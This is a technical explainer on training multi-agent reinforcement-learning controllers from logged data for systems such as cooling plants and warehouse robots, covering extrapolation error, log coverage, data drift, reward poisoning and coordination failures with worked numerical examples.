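# Deploying Multi-Agent Controllers Trained on Logged Data: Risks and Safety Measures

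## How several controllers are learned from logged data

A multi-agent controller is a set of decision-making programs that run one system together, each responsible for its own part. For example, there may be a program for each cooling unit in a cooling plant, each electronic sign on a road network, or each robot in a warehouse. Each program is an agent, and the learned rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes is its policy. Agents usually learn their policies through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and gradually favours the actions that led to higher rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) applies this method to several agents at once. In offline MARL, the agents learn from logs, a fixed set of recordings of the system's past operation, and have no contact with the system until training is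 over.

### Why train on recordings

Trial and error is poorly suited to machinery in service. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a robot cannot safely crash thousands of times, and a network controller cannot deliberately overload a production backbone to find a better routing rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) gives two reasons for keeping the learner away from a live data centre. Exploration can overheat the machines and shut servers down, and it may take a long time when there are many possible states and settings.

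A simulator removes the danger, if someone can build one. Formanek, Jeewa and colleagues (2023) introduced a public collection of datasets for offline MARL in *Off-the-Grid MARL*. They point out that many industrial systems consist of several interacting agents and are difficult to model in a purpose-built simulator, and that the need for coordination arguably makes the simulator even harder to create. Their examples of such systems include traffic management, ride-sharing fleets, train networks and electricity grids. However, operators can often record these systems as they run and store the data in bulk.

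The argument is stronger for some operators than for others. A cooling plant produces logs as a by-product of running. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reports that high-quality real-world data costs orders of magnitude more for robots than for language modelling, so the owner of a robot fleet may not have a large log.

### The formal setting

Researchers describe the problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions. In the version that Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the process has these parts (the cooling examples are only illustrations):

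- a set of n agents, say ten cooling units;
- a set of states s, each a complete description of the system at one moment, including temperatures that no sensor measures;
- for each agent i a set of actions aᵢ, such as five fan speeds, which together make up the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), one number that the whole team shares, for instance the electricity saved in the last five minutes;
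- for each agent a set of local observations oᵢ, with a function that gives the probability of each observation;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, and a horizon, the number of steps until the process ends.

No agent has access to the state s. Instead, each agent i has a local policy πᵢ that maps its history hᵢ of past actions and observations to its next action. The local policies together form the joint policy, and the aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is weighted at about 35%. Some engineers simplify the policy by making it depend only on the latest observation, but Amato warns that the result can be arbitrarily worse than a policy that uses the history.

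The split into local views makes the problem much harder. For example, if two agents each have two possible sensor readings and two possible actions over five steps, each agent can encounter 31 different observation histories. Each therefore has 2³¹ possible deterministic policies, about two billion, and the pair has 2⁶², more than four billion billion. That is too many to search exhaustively, so learning methods approximate, and when they learn from logs, their approximations depend on what was recorded.

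### What a log contains

A log is a list of transitions. Each transition records every agent's observation, action and next observation for one time step, along with the reward or rewards. Each dataset in *Off-the-Grid MARL* has about a million transitions. A log meant for training under safety limits also records a number, called a cost, for each violation.

The behaviour policy is whatever controlled the system during the recording. It may have been a human operator, a fixed rule, an older learned controller, or a mixture that changed from shift to shift, and the people who train on the log may not know which. The behaviour policy matters because the log shows only the consequences of the actions it took. If a fixed rule always opened a valve at 27 degrees, the log contains no case in which the valve stayed shut at that temperature, and recording more data under the same rule would not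 add one.

### Q-values and one Bellman backup

Most of the methods in this field turn a log into a policy by way of the Q-value, the learned prediction of total future reward after a given action in a given situation. Once the Q-values are in place, the policy is simple: take the action with the highest one. The learning step is the Bellman backup, which corrects the estimate for one moment by means of the estimates for the next:

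Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

Here h is the history so far, a is the joint action, r is the reward that followed, and h′ is the history one step later. The maximum is over all joint actions a′ available at h′, and the learning rate α is the fraction of the correction applied in each update.

Suppose two cooling units can each run low or high, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. One transition in the log has the first unit on high and the second on low, followed by a reward of 3. The current Q-value of that joint action is 10. In the next situation, the current estimates are 4 for both units low, 7 for low and high, 6 for high and low, and 10 for both high. The target uses the largest of these, so it is 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Because α is 0.5, the update moves the Q-value halfway from 10 to 12, giving 11. When training later reaches a transition that led into this one, the 11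 enters that calculation, so later rewards come to affect the estimates for earlier actions.

The target uses the estimate for "both high" whether or not the log contains any case of it. If the log contains none, the 10 is a guess, and that guess has raised a neighbouring value. This is extrapolation error, which the next section covers.

Real systems have too many situations for a table, so a neural network estimates the Q-values, and training adjusts its weights to shrink the squared gap between estimate and target over batches of stored transitions. Ordinary online learning also uses stored transitions, but it keeps adding the results of the agents' latest choices, whereas the offline dataset never changes. The classical proof that Q-learning converges on correct values assumes, among other things, a single agent, a full view of the state, and proper exploration, none of which holds in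 offline MARL.

### Centralised training, decentralised execution

The example treated the two units as if one program chose for both. This becomes impractical with many units, because ten units with five fan speeds each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, nearly ten million, and the program would need every unit's observations at every step. Agents that each learn alone avoid these problems but often coordinate badly. The common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents are trained on all their data together but each acts on its own observations in operation. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, calls this the dominant coordination model in current research and applications.

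The simplest way to do it is to write the joint Q-value as a sum of individual ones:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Training compares the sum with the shared reward, so each agent's term comes to reflect some information about the team. The sum is largest when every term is largest, so each agent can maximise its own term without consulting the others, and the ten cooling units compare 50 values instead of ten million. A widely used algorithm called QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function that still rises whenever any agent's term rises, so each agent can still choose its action separately. The agents need this combining function only in training. Neither the sum nor QMIX's function can represent every task, and Amato says that QMIX's function should fail where the right action for one agent depends on what another does at the same moment. Other methods keep a separate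 policy for each agent and train them all against one central value estimate, called a "centralised critic".

Logs suit this arrangement because an operator who already stores all agents' records in one place has the central data that training requires. But *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) notes that the methods typically assume a fixed set of agents. They often adapt poorly when the set changes at deployment.

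### Three routes to a running policy

The word "offline" causes confusion because some writers use it for the training phase of any centrally trained system, whether or not it uses a simulator. In practice, the training routes differ in where the experience comes from.

An operator can train a policy on logged data alone and then deploy it. Only this method produces an offline-trained policy in the strict sense.

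An operator can instead train the agents in a simulator, where they can explore freely, and then transfer the result to the real system. The 2020 data-centre study took this route, although it describes its training as offline. It recorded data from a cooling testbed, fitted models that predict the temperature and humidity of the supply air and the power draw of the cooling coils, and trained the learner against those models, planning to deploy it on the real plant afterwards. A simulator built from logs has the same gaps as the logs. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes a cruder kind that looks up the most similar recorded situations and actions and replays what followed. If nothing similar was recorded, the nearest match may be very different from the case being simulated.

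The remaining option is to train on logs and then continue learning on the system. The multi-agent decision transformer, one of the methods Amato covers, first uses the log to train one network to predict which action the behaviour policy took and another to predict the return. Ordinary online learning then starts from both networks. In StarCraft battles, a simulated benchmark, this took considerably fewer interactions than learning from scratch. On a physical plant, even reduced exploration brings back the danger that led the operator to use logs.

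### Safe training is not safe operation

Training on logged data alone cannot damage the plant, since no action reaches the plant during training. This safety does not carry over to the finished policy. The log describes the situations that the behaviour policy brought about. A new policy is worth installing only if it acts differently, and it will then bring about different situations, for which the log provides less information about what happens next.

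Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also note that offline training carries no immediate safety risk, but that the mismatch between the data and the actual environment makes it difficult to deploy a safe policy. Policies trained offline with safety limits, they write, are often either unsafe or overly cautious. They illustrate this with a type of network that takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs and is meant to meet both. They set a range of cost targets and measured the trained policies' actual costs. On one task the policies exceeded the limit, on another they stayed needlessly far below it, and on a third they did both, depending on the target.

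Some methods guarantee, with high probability, a policy that performs at least as well as the behaviour policy. According to *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tight guarantee requires each action to appear in each state a prohibitively large number of times, and even then it covers performance but not safety. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that different families of learned controllers offer once they are running. It classes offline learning from a fixed dataset as reinforcement learning without a model of the system's dynamics, and lists that family's guarantees as "none intrinsic", so any assurance has to come from something added to the controller.

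The problem is worse with several agents, because the plant can change in ways not covered by any individual policy's training data. Hu and colleagues observe that offline-trained policies often fail when the combination of agents is new or the dynamics have changed. Taking one cooling unit out for repair would create both conditions.

### The promise and the caution in *Off-the-Grid MARL*

Formanek and colleagues write that learning cooperative controllers from large datasets "promises to unlock enormous value for real-world applications", but they think the field lacks shared data for comparing methods. Offline learning has since been used in operating facilities, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% in a production data centre.

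In Formanek and colleagues' own results, all from simulation, performance depended heavily on the training method. In Pursuit, a chase game with eight agents, QMIX learning online produced behaviour policies with a mean return of 79.5. The same algorithm, trained only on the best of the resulting logs, reached 6.7. Copying the recorded actions reached 78.3, and a method that builds its value targets only from recorded actions reached 92.7. A policy learned from logs can therefore perform better or much worse than the policies that produced them. Formanek and colleagues could tell how well each finished policy performed because they ran it for 100 episodes in the game. They acknowledge that such runs may be expensive, slow or dangerous on a real system.

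The logs are also easier to learn from than an operator's would be. Reinforcement-learning agents generated all of them except one set of recordings of people playing a game. For each dataset, the researchers used three independently trained teams and added some random actions so that the log would cover many situations. Formanek and colleagues say that real behaviour policies are more likely to be human operators or hand-crafted controllers, and there is no reason for these to vary their actions to help a later learner. Three years later, the datasets in *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* (2026) still come from agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulated tasks.

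The closing pages of *Off-the-Grid MARL* include a three-sentence caution about deployment, under the heading of potential negative societal impacts. It says that real-world use of a model trained by offline MARL "requires careful consideration of safety measures" and asks practitioners to implement such models safely and responsibly. For the measures themselves, it cites a review of safe reinforcement learning and one algorithm for learning from logs under safety constraints. Formanek and colleagues are more concrete in the appendix's datasheet, where they answer a question about which tasks the data should not be used for by saying that the data comes from simplified environments and does not necessarily generalise to the real world.

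## Errors about actions and events missing from the logs

The Bellman backup in the previous section relied on a guessed value of 10 for running both cooling units on high. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error, meaning that the learner assigns unrealistic values to actions that its data does not cover. Researchers call an action out-of-distribution if the log rarely or never contains it in the situation at hand.

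### How one wrong estimate spreads

Suppose running both units on high would overload a shared power supply, so the true value of that joint action is 2, and the other three estimates are correct. The best joint action is then low and high, with a value of 7, and the correct target is 3 + 0.9 × 7 = 9.3. The backup computed a target of 12 instead, so it raised the Q-value of the earlier joint action from 10 to 11 when it should have lowered it to 9.65. That Q-value is now wrong even though the log records the earlier action accurately.

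If the guess for "both high" had been far too low instead, it would have done no harm here, because the maximum would have been 7. Errors may be too low as often as too high, but taking the maximum tends to select the ones that are too high. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, extrapolation error is not necessarily biased upwards, but maximisation can turn it into a persistent overestimate.

Later backups carry the error to earlier moments. The best next value was too high by 3, which makes the target too high by 2.7. If the best action at each earlier step leads into the next, repeated updates make the value one step further back too high by 2.43, and the value ten steps back too high by about 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, about 2.7 of the original 3 would remain after ten steps. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping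 Error Reduction*, express the general rule as a bound:

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

Here ζₖ is the total error in an estimate after round k of training, and δₖ is the new error from that round, the gap between the network's estimate and its target. The maximum is over the next actions a′, and E is the average over the next states s′. Training shrinks δₖ only for actions in the log, so δₖ can stay large for other actions.

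When a neural network estimates the values, these errors can also feed back on themselves. The network uses the same weights for every estimate, so an update that raises the value of a recorded action tends to raise the values of similar unrecorded actions. Those higher values enter the next training target, which raises the recorded action's value again. If the unrecorded action's estimate rises sufficiently faster than the recorded action's, the values grow without limit.

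An online learner would correct the estimate by trying the overrated action and seeing the overload. An offline learner can't try the action, so it gets no such correction. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in current methods, where errors accumulate through the updates because no new transitions correct them.

Fujimoto and colleagues add that even when a log includes an action, it may have too few examples to show how often each outcome follows. The learner then treats the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities. Training also gives most weight to the situations most common in the log, which may differ from those the new policy brings about.

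Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions. In one test, two learners trained side by side on identical data, but only one controlled the robot. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another test, the log held a million transitions from a trained expert. The offline learner soon began choosing actions unlike the expert's, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. The estimates were also highly unstable when the learner trained on a large log with deliberately varied actions.

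Kumar and colleagues tested whether a shortage of data could explain such failures by training policies on varying amounts of expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policies earned negative returns while their Q-values, the learner's predictions of return, were large and positive, and more samples did not close the gap. Operators therefore cannot rely on Q-values to warn them of failure, because the values may be high even when a policy is about to fail.

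### Why more agents make it worse

A plant that logs one joint action every five minutes collects 105,120 records a year. At that rate, the ten cooling units of the previous section would need about 93 years to try each of their 9,765,625 joint actions once, even if the state never changed. A log of a million transitions, the usual size in *Off-the-Grid MARL*, would cover at most about a tenth of these joint actions.

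A combination of actions can be missing from the logs even when each action in it is common. Suppose the ten units chose their speeds independently during logging, and each new policy selects a speed that its unit used 20% of the time in the current state. Each choice is well recorded, but the probability of all ten occurring together in that state is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

Jin and Montana (2025), in *Partial Action Replacement*, conclude that a joint action in which every agent follows its new policy is almost always out-of-distribution. They prove that if the agents acted independently in the log, the departure from the recorded data grows only in proportion to the number of agents whose actions change. A learner can therefore train conservatively by changing only a few agents' actions in each target. This helps less when the agents coordinated tightly. If one pump always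 closed as another opened, changing either pump alone produces a combination that the log lacks. The method also limits the departure only in the training targets, because all the agents follow their new policies at once in operation.

When the joint Q-value is a sum of individual values, the errors add up too. A simple calculation gives a sense of the size. Assume that:

- the total value is a plain sum over ten agents, each with five actions;
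- each agent's five actions are in truth equally good;
- each of the 50 estimates carries an independent error from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The largest of five such errors is about 1.16 on average. Each agent selects its largest estimate, so the total across ten agents is too high by about 11.6, even though each estimate is unbiased. If the same errors recur at every step and nothing corrects them, the bias b in the targets settles where b = γ(b + 11.6). With γ = 0.9, b is about 105, compared with 10.5 for one agent.

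The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If one action is far better than the other four, the agent usually selects it and the bias almost vanishes. An error common to all five estimates does not affect the choice. The 11.6 is the sum of ten errors, each of which an agent has selected for being high. The number of joint actions alone would not produce so large a figure, since independent standard normal errors on all 9,765,625 joint actions would have a largest value of only about 5.3.

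Small experiments show the effect in training. *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy problem with five agents and three states. Each agent can stay, move up or move down, which gives 243 joint actions, and the team must reach one of the states and remain there. The log held 1,000 samples, all with rewards above 80% of the maximum. When QMIX, the widely used algorithm from the previous section, was trained on this log without changes for offline use, its value estimates grew exponentially, far past the highest possible return, and the policy was poor. Because the example always has five agents, it does not show how much of the error came from the number of agents and how much from the lack of low-reward samples in the log.

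In *Believe What You See*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2021) varied the number of agents. Each agent chose between two actions, and the team earned a reward only when all of them chose correctly. The researchers trained on 32 recorded episodes and kept the number of successful episodes equal across team sizes. They tested BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues had designed to prevent extrapolation error by considering only actions similar to those in the log. Its estimates diverged with four agents, even though four agents have just 16 joint actions. A method that computed targets only from recorded actions stayed accurate with both two and four agents.

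Yang and colleagues also proved a bound on how far errors about unrecorded actions can reach into the values of recorded ones, for systems in which each action has one certain outcome. In the simplest case, every recorded action leads to an unrecorded one with the same probability p, and the bound becomes:

largest error on recorded actions ≤ γp / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p))] × largest extrapolation error on unrecorded actions

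With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.83 when p is 1%, 4.7 when p is 10% and 8.2 when p is 50%. Adding agents raises p unless the log also grows. The bound is a worst case for a fixed error on unrecorded actions. In a neural network, that error can grow during training, as in the loop described above.

In Yang and colleagues' StarCraft tests, QMIX and the multi-agent versions of two established offline methods also performed poorly. Copying the recorded actions worked reasonably well because it involves no value estimates that could be inflated. The chase game in *Off-the-Grid MARL* showed the same pattern.

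### Why the size of a log says little about its quality

Data volume, which operators often use to describe their logs, and average return, which researchers commonly use, can both mislead. Formanek, Beyers and colleagues (2026) compared two logs of the same StarCraft battle from different research groups in *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They selected 4,992 episodes from each log so that the returns matched. Both sets had a mean return of 12.05 and a standard deviation of 4.36, and charts of the two distributions looked the same. One algorithm, trained ten times on each set, still reached significantly different levels of performance.

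In one log, only 10% of the combinations of state and joint action were distinct, compared with 83% in the other. The first log's roughly 140,000 transitions thus contained only about 14,000 distinct combinations. This difference in coverage is a plausible reason for the gap in performance, though the experiment did not vary coverage alone.

But more variety is not always better. Formanek and colleagues also correlated the properties of 43 StarCraft datasets, in three collections, with published results. A higher mean return was the most reliable sign of a better policy. The number of transitions mattered greatly in the collection whose datasets varied widely in size, but in another collection larger datasets went with slightly worse results for most methods. The share of distinct combinations had a weak negative correlation with performance (−0.21 and −0.32) for the two algorithms with results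 in all three collections, whereas earlier single-agent work had mostly found that diversity helped.

Part of the difficulty is the measure itself. In one collection, nearly every combination counted as distinct because the observations were much more detailed. A cooling plant with precise temperature sensors would probably score close to 1 for the same reason, even if its operators had never changed a setting. An engineer would learn more by checking which joint actions the log contains in the situations that matter.

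The benefit of a larger log also depends on the training method. In Kumar and colleagues' test, the standard algorithm still performed poorly with more data, but Shao and colleagues found that their conservative method improved as they gave it more episodes of a difficult StarCraft battle.

### What operating logs leave out

All 88 datasets in the repository that accompanies *Putting Data at the Centre* come from simulators, where a crash does no damage. Operators and fixed rules at a real plant prevent certain events, with good reason, so the plant's log doesn't include them.

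Logs can lack examples of failures because operators prevented them. If a careful operator slows a pump when its vibration rises, the log contains slow pumps and no broken ones, and it includes no penalty for running fast under strong vibration. In the Hopper test with expert data, the learner did not learn from a log of good decisions that other decisions were bad. The 1,000 samples in the five-agent problem had the same defect because the researchers had included only high rewards. A clean safety record can therefore make a poor training log, since a method that learns from recorded violations has very little to learn from.

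Formanek and colleagues found that performance usually fell when high returns were uncommon in a dataset. They concluded that most existing methods fail to focus on good strategies that are rare in the data.

An operator may act on something the logs don't record, such as a noise, a smell or a phone call from the maintenance team. Statisticians call such a factor a hidden confounder if it affects both the action and the outcome. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) gives the example of a game in which the offline data omits the player's health. A learner trained on that data cannot reliably predict what a different policy would have achieved.

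An unlogged condition can make a safer action look more dangerous. Suppose a cooling unit has a worn bearing for 100 of 1,000 recorded hours. The operator can hear the wear, and runs the unit at low speed for 90 of those 100 hours but for only 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Low speed halves the hourly risk of a shutdown, from 40% to 20% with a worn bearing and from 2% to 1% with a healthy one. The log doesn't record wear. It shows shutdowns in about 10.5% of low-speed hours and 2.5% of high-speed hours. A learner would estimate that low speed is about four times as dangerous, and more hours of the same operation would only increase its confidence in that wrong estimate.

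Dividing control among several agents adds another source of hidden reasons for the logged actions. A human operator may have watched the whole plant from a control room and set all ten units together. The separate agents that replace the operator may have to imitate or improve on those decisions without the information the operator used.

Operators usually keep fans, valves and pumps well inside their limits, so the logged settings cover only a narrow range. A network can estimate values between recorded settings more easily than values beyond the outermost ones, where no data constrains the estimate. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured the effect for continuous actions. The recorded actions had an average magnitude of about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum. Policies that chose the action with the highest Q-value almost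 always picked one at the edge of the allowed range, even with layer normalisation, a common technique for stabilising networks.

If the estimated value is still rising at the edge of the recorded settings, the network tends to continue the slope, which puts the maximum at the limit of the allowed range. A rise along one dimension of the action is enough to make the controller choose a setting that nobody intended. Ten units with one continuous setting each have ten such dimensions, so this error has more chances to occur than with a single unit.

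Algorithms trained on logged data show a similar weakness in video games with a fixed set of actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) trained existing algorithms on Atari recordings, each from a single behaviour policy, and found that they performed worse than that policy. Some of the methods ignore extrapolation error, and the paper attributed their poor results to unstable value estimates on data with little variety.

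A log can become outdated when conditions change after the recording, such as when filters clog, engineers replace compressors, or a data centre fills with different servers. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in a system with a finite number of states and actions, Q-learning on a fixed log finds the optimal values for a process whose transition probabilities equal the frequencies in the log. They were concerned with logs that are too small to match the real process. If a log once matched the real process but is now outdated, Q-learning likewise finds the optimal values for a process that differs from the real one.

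For example, suppose that opening a valve led to a cool state, worth 10, in 95% of recorded cases, and otherwise to a warm state, worth 4. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the learned value of opening the valve is 0.9 × 9.7 = 8.73. If the heat exchanger has since become dirty and opening the valve now leads to the cool state only 80% of the time, the true value is 0.9 × 8.8 = 7.92, assuming the two states are worth as much as before. If they are worth less, the error is larger.

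Unlike extrapolation error, drift can make well-recorded actions unsafe. Opening the valve appears often in the log, so a method that keeps the policy close to the log would not discourage it. Only newer data or a check on the running system can reveal the change. Changes may also affect agents whose own equipment is unchanged. For example, a stronger compressor in one unit alters the air that its neighbours receive.

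It is hard to say how often these gaps cause trouble in industry. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which covers chemical plants and similar facilities, warns only in general terms that extrapolation error can produce policies that perform poorly once deployed. The multi-agent experiments described above establish the mechanism of extrapolation error well, but they all ran in simulators and do not link a loss or an accident at a working plant to something missing from its log.

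### Deliberately corrupted logs

Someone with access to a log could also alter it on purpose, an attack known as data poisoning. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studied an attacker who changes the recorded rewards so that several agents learn a policy the attacker has chosen. The study found that the changed rewards can lead the agents to the wrong equilibrium, meaning a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The attacker's target need not have been an equilibrium under the true rewards. The study also considered attackers who keep their changes small to avoid detection, so a log that looks normal at a glance may still be unsafe.

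*Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) extended the question to other ways of altering the data, in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. It explains that results about poisoning a single learner do not directly apply to several learners. Learners that penalise actions that the logs cover poorly may withstand a crude attack. This suggests that conservative training offers some protection, though the study does not present it as a complete defence.

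Work on defences is at an earlier stage. The 2022 study was presented as a first step toward a defence. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) addresses learning that tolerates corrupted data, again for two players with opposed interests. Its guarantees may not apply to a cooling plant or a robot fleet, where many agents share a goal. Cooperating agents all learn from the same reward, so one falsified value enters the training of every agent. A faulty electricity meter could do similar damage without an attacker. Whatever algorithm they choose, operators can restrict who may edit the logs, keep protected copies and compare the recorded rewards with independent measurements before training starts.

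## Coordination failures between separately acting policies

Agents trained on an accurate log with many examples of every action can still fail to coordinate. This happens when the log contains several good ways of working as a team, and each agent chooses one without knowing which the others have chosen.

### Two carts in an aisle

Suppose two driverless carts meet head-on in a warehouse aisle. They pass if both keep left or both keep right, and collide otherwise. Passing earns +1 and colliding earns −10. In half of the logged encounters both carts kept left, and in the other half both kept right, so the log contains no collisions and its average reward is +1. Each cart learns from its own records that left and right are each worth +1.

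If each cart then copies the recorded frequencies independently, it keeps left half the time. Two of the four equally likely combinations are collisions, so the average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5. Each cart takes only actions that are common in its own records, but the separate policies lose the link between the two carts' choices.

Even with a clear majority in the log, independent copies can collide often. If both carts kept left in 90% of the recorded encounters, the copies collide 18% of the time and average −0.98. The average is positive only if the majority exceeds about 95%.

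Always taking the highest-valued action doesn't solve the problem either, because the two actions are tied in value and small training errors determine which one a cart picks. If each cart has its own network, the ties break independently, and about half of all training runs produce a pair that collides at every encounter.

Recording some collisions would help only if the method can represent how the value of one cart's action depends on the other's. The sum of individual values described earlier cannot express that left is good only when the other cart also keeps left. If the log held all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum would assign −4.5 to every combination.

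*A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (Barde, Foerster and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment, in which two agents score 1 for choosing the same direction and 0 otherwise. The logs included mismatches, so the data was enough to learn the value of every combination. When both agents had chosen at random in the log, independent copies scored 0.55. In another log, one agent had gone left and the other right 75% of the time each, for an average score of 0.375. Each copy took its own agent's most common action, so they always went opposite ways and scored 0. A method with a centrally trained value estimate also scored 0 on this log, because its conservatism kept each agent close to its logged behavior.

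### When shared parameters or a tie-break would help

Shared parameters (both carts running the same network) would prevent the collisions if the carts take the highest-valued action instead of sampling and receive the same inputs in this situation. If they sample, each still has an even chance of choosing either side. If their inputs differ, for example because the network also receives the battery level, the two copies may break the tie differently.

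An agreed rule, such as "keep left whenever two carts meet", is more dependable if every cart applies it. The rule should apply even when the learned values are not exactly tied, because they seldom are. Engineers could also remove the keep-right encounters from the log before training, leaving only one convention to learn.

Sharing parameters is a disadvantage when agents have to act differently. In *AlberDICE*, Matsunaga, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a game in which two agents each choose A or B, earning 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Two identical networks that receive identical inputs and choose actions without sampling would always make the same choice and earn nothing.

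In a harsher version of the game, the agents lose 2 points if both choose B. One log contained A with A, which fails, and the two successful combinations, A with B and B with A, but never B with B. B looked better to each agent because it appeared only in successes, while A also appeared in a failure. The offline method of Yang and colleagues chose B for both agents, even though it avoids extrapolation error about individual actions and had kept its value estimates accurate in their own tests.

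### Best responses to logged partners

Many training methods improve one agent's action while holding its partners' actions at their recorded values. Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024) call this "Best Response Under Data" in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*. They note that several leading offline methods use it, and that the obvious alternative, responding to the partners' current policies, has worked poorly on logged data.

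Their simplest demonstration is a game in which agents x and y each choose a number and both receive the product as a reward:

R = aₓ · aᵧ

The reward is positive when the two agents' numbers have the same sign. The slope of the reward with respect to agent x's number is aᵧ, y's current number, so x should raise its number when aᵧ is positive. A best response to the log instead uses the average recorded aᵧ for agent x and the average recorded aₓ for agent y.

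In one test, the recorded numbers were spread evenly between −1 and 1, and their averages happened to be −0.02 for x and 0.04 for y. Training improved each agent's response to its partner's recorded numbers rather than to its partner's current policy, so it always raised x's number and lowered y's, wherever the two policies started. For example, if both start at 0.5, the reward is 0.25. After 500 updates with a learning rate of 0.1, they reach 2.5 and −0.5, and the reward falls to −1.25.

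Another of the games rewards agents for choosing equal numbers. If the logged settings of two valves averaged 0.3 and 0.7, each valve's agent would learn to match the other's old average. The valves would end up at 0.7 and 0.3, as far apart as before.

More varied data can make coordination worse. In a game that Tilbury and colleagues call Twin Peaks, the best joint actions are about (0.61, 0.61) and (−0.61, −0.61) with the constants they chose. If the logged actions are centred on zero, both agents learn to play zero, however large the log is. If they are centred on the positive peak, the paper's formula gives a learned action of 0.61 when the logged actions have no spread, 0.44 when their standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.24 when it is 1.

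Their remedy is to train more often on records whose joint action resembles what the current policies would do. Each record receives the priority

max(e^(−αd²), ε)

where d is the distance between the recorded joint action and the current one, α sets how quickly the priority falls with distance, and ε keeps distant records from disappearing altogether. With this change, the agents found the peak in Twin Peaks on every log tested, including logs with a wide spread. Tilbury and colleagues report that the method also helped in a two-agent version of HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, on two logs with ten training runs each.

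The games have two agents, no changing state and a known reward. Tilbury and colleagues acknowledge that a good distance measure is hard to find when actions have many dimensions. Prioritisation also depends on where the policies start. If one cart currently steers left and the other steers equally far right, the recorded actions "both left" and "both right" are equally distant from what the carts do now, so prioritisation favours neither.

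### Logs that reflect partners' old habits

The problem is harder when each agent's log omits the other agents' actions, as it might when different companies own the vehicles on a road. The partners then appear only as part of the environment. An agent's log shows how often each outcome followed its actions while its partners behaved as they used to, and those frequencies become wrong once the partners have new policies. *Offline Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2021) calls this error transition bias.

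A game with two cooling units, each with settings A and B, illustrates this coordination failure. The reward is 5 if unit 1 uses A and unit 2 uses B, 6 if unit 1 uses B and unit 2 uses A, and 1 if both use the same setting. During logging, unit 1 used A 80% of the time and unit 2 used A 40% of the time. For unit 1, B therefore appears to be worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0, and A appears to be worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Unit 1 chooses A and misses the best combination because unit 2 usually used B during logging, which made B look worse for unit 1.

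Jiang and Lu make two corrections. Value deviation raises the probability of outcomes that are better than average, on the assumption that the partners are also improving. It multiplies the recorded probability of each next state s′ by

1 + (V(s′) − E[V]) / |E[V]|

and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here V(s′) is the value of that next state and E[V] is the average value over the possible next states. Transition normalisation first treats all the recorded outcomes of an action as equally likely, which removes the influence of how often the partners used to choose each action. The table shows what each unit would estimate in this game.

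| | Recorded frequencies | Value deviation only | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, setting A | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Unit 1, setting B | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Unit 2, setting A | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Unit 2, setting B | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Resulting choice (unit 1, unit 2) | A, B | B, B | B, A |
| Actual reward | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Value deviation alone makes the outcome worse, because it persuades unit 1 to switch but not unit 2.

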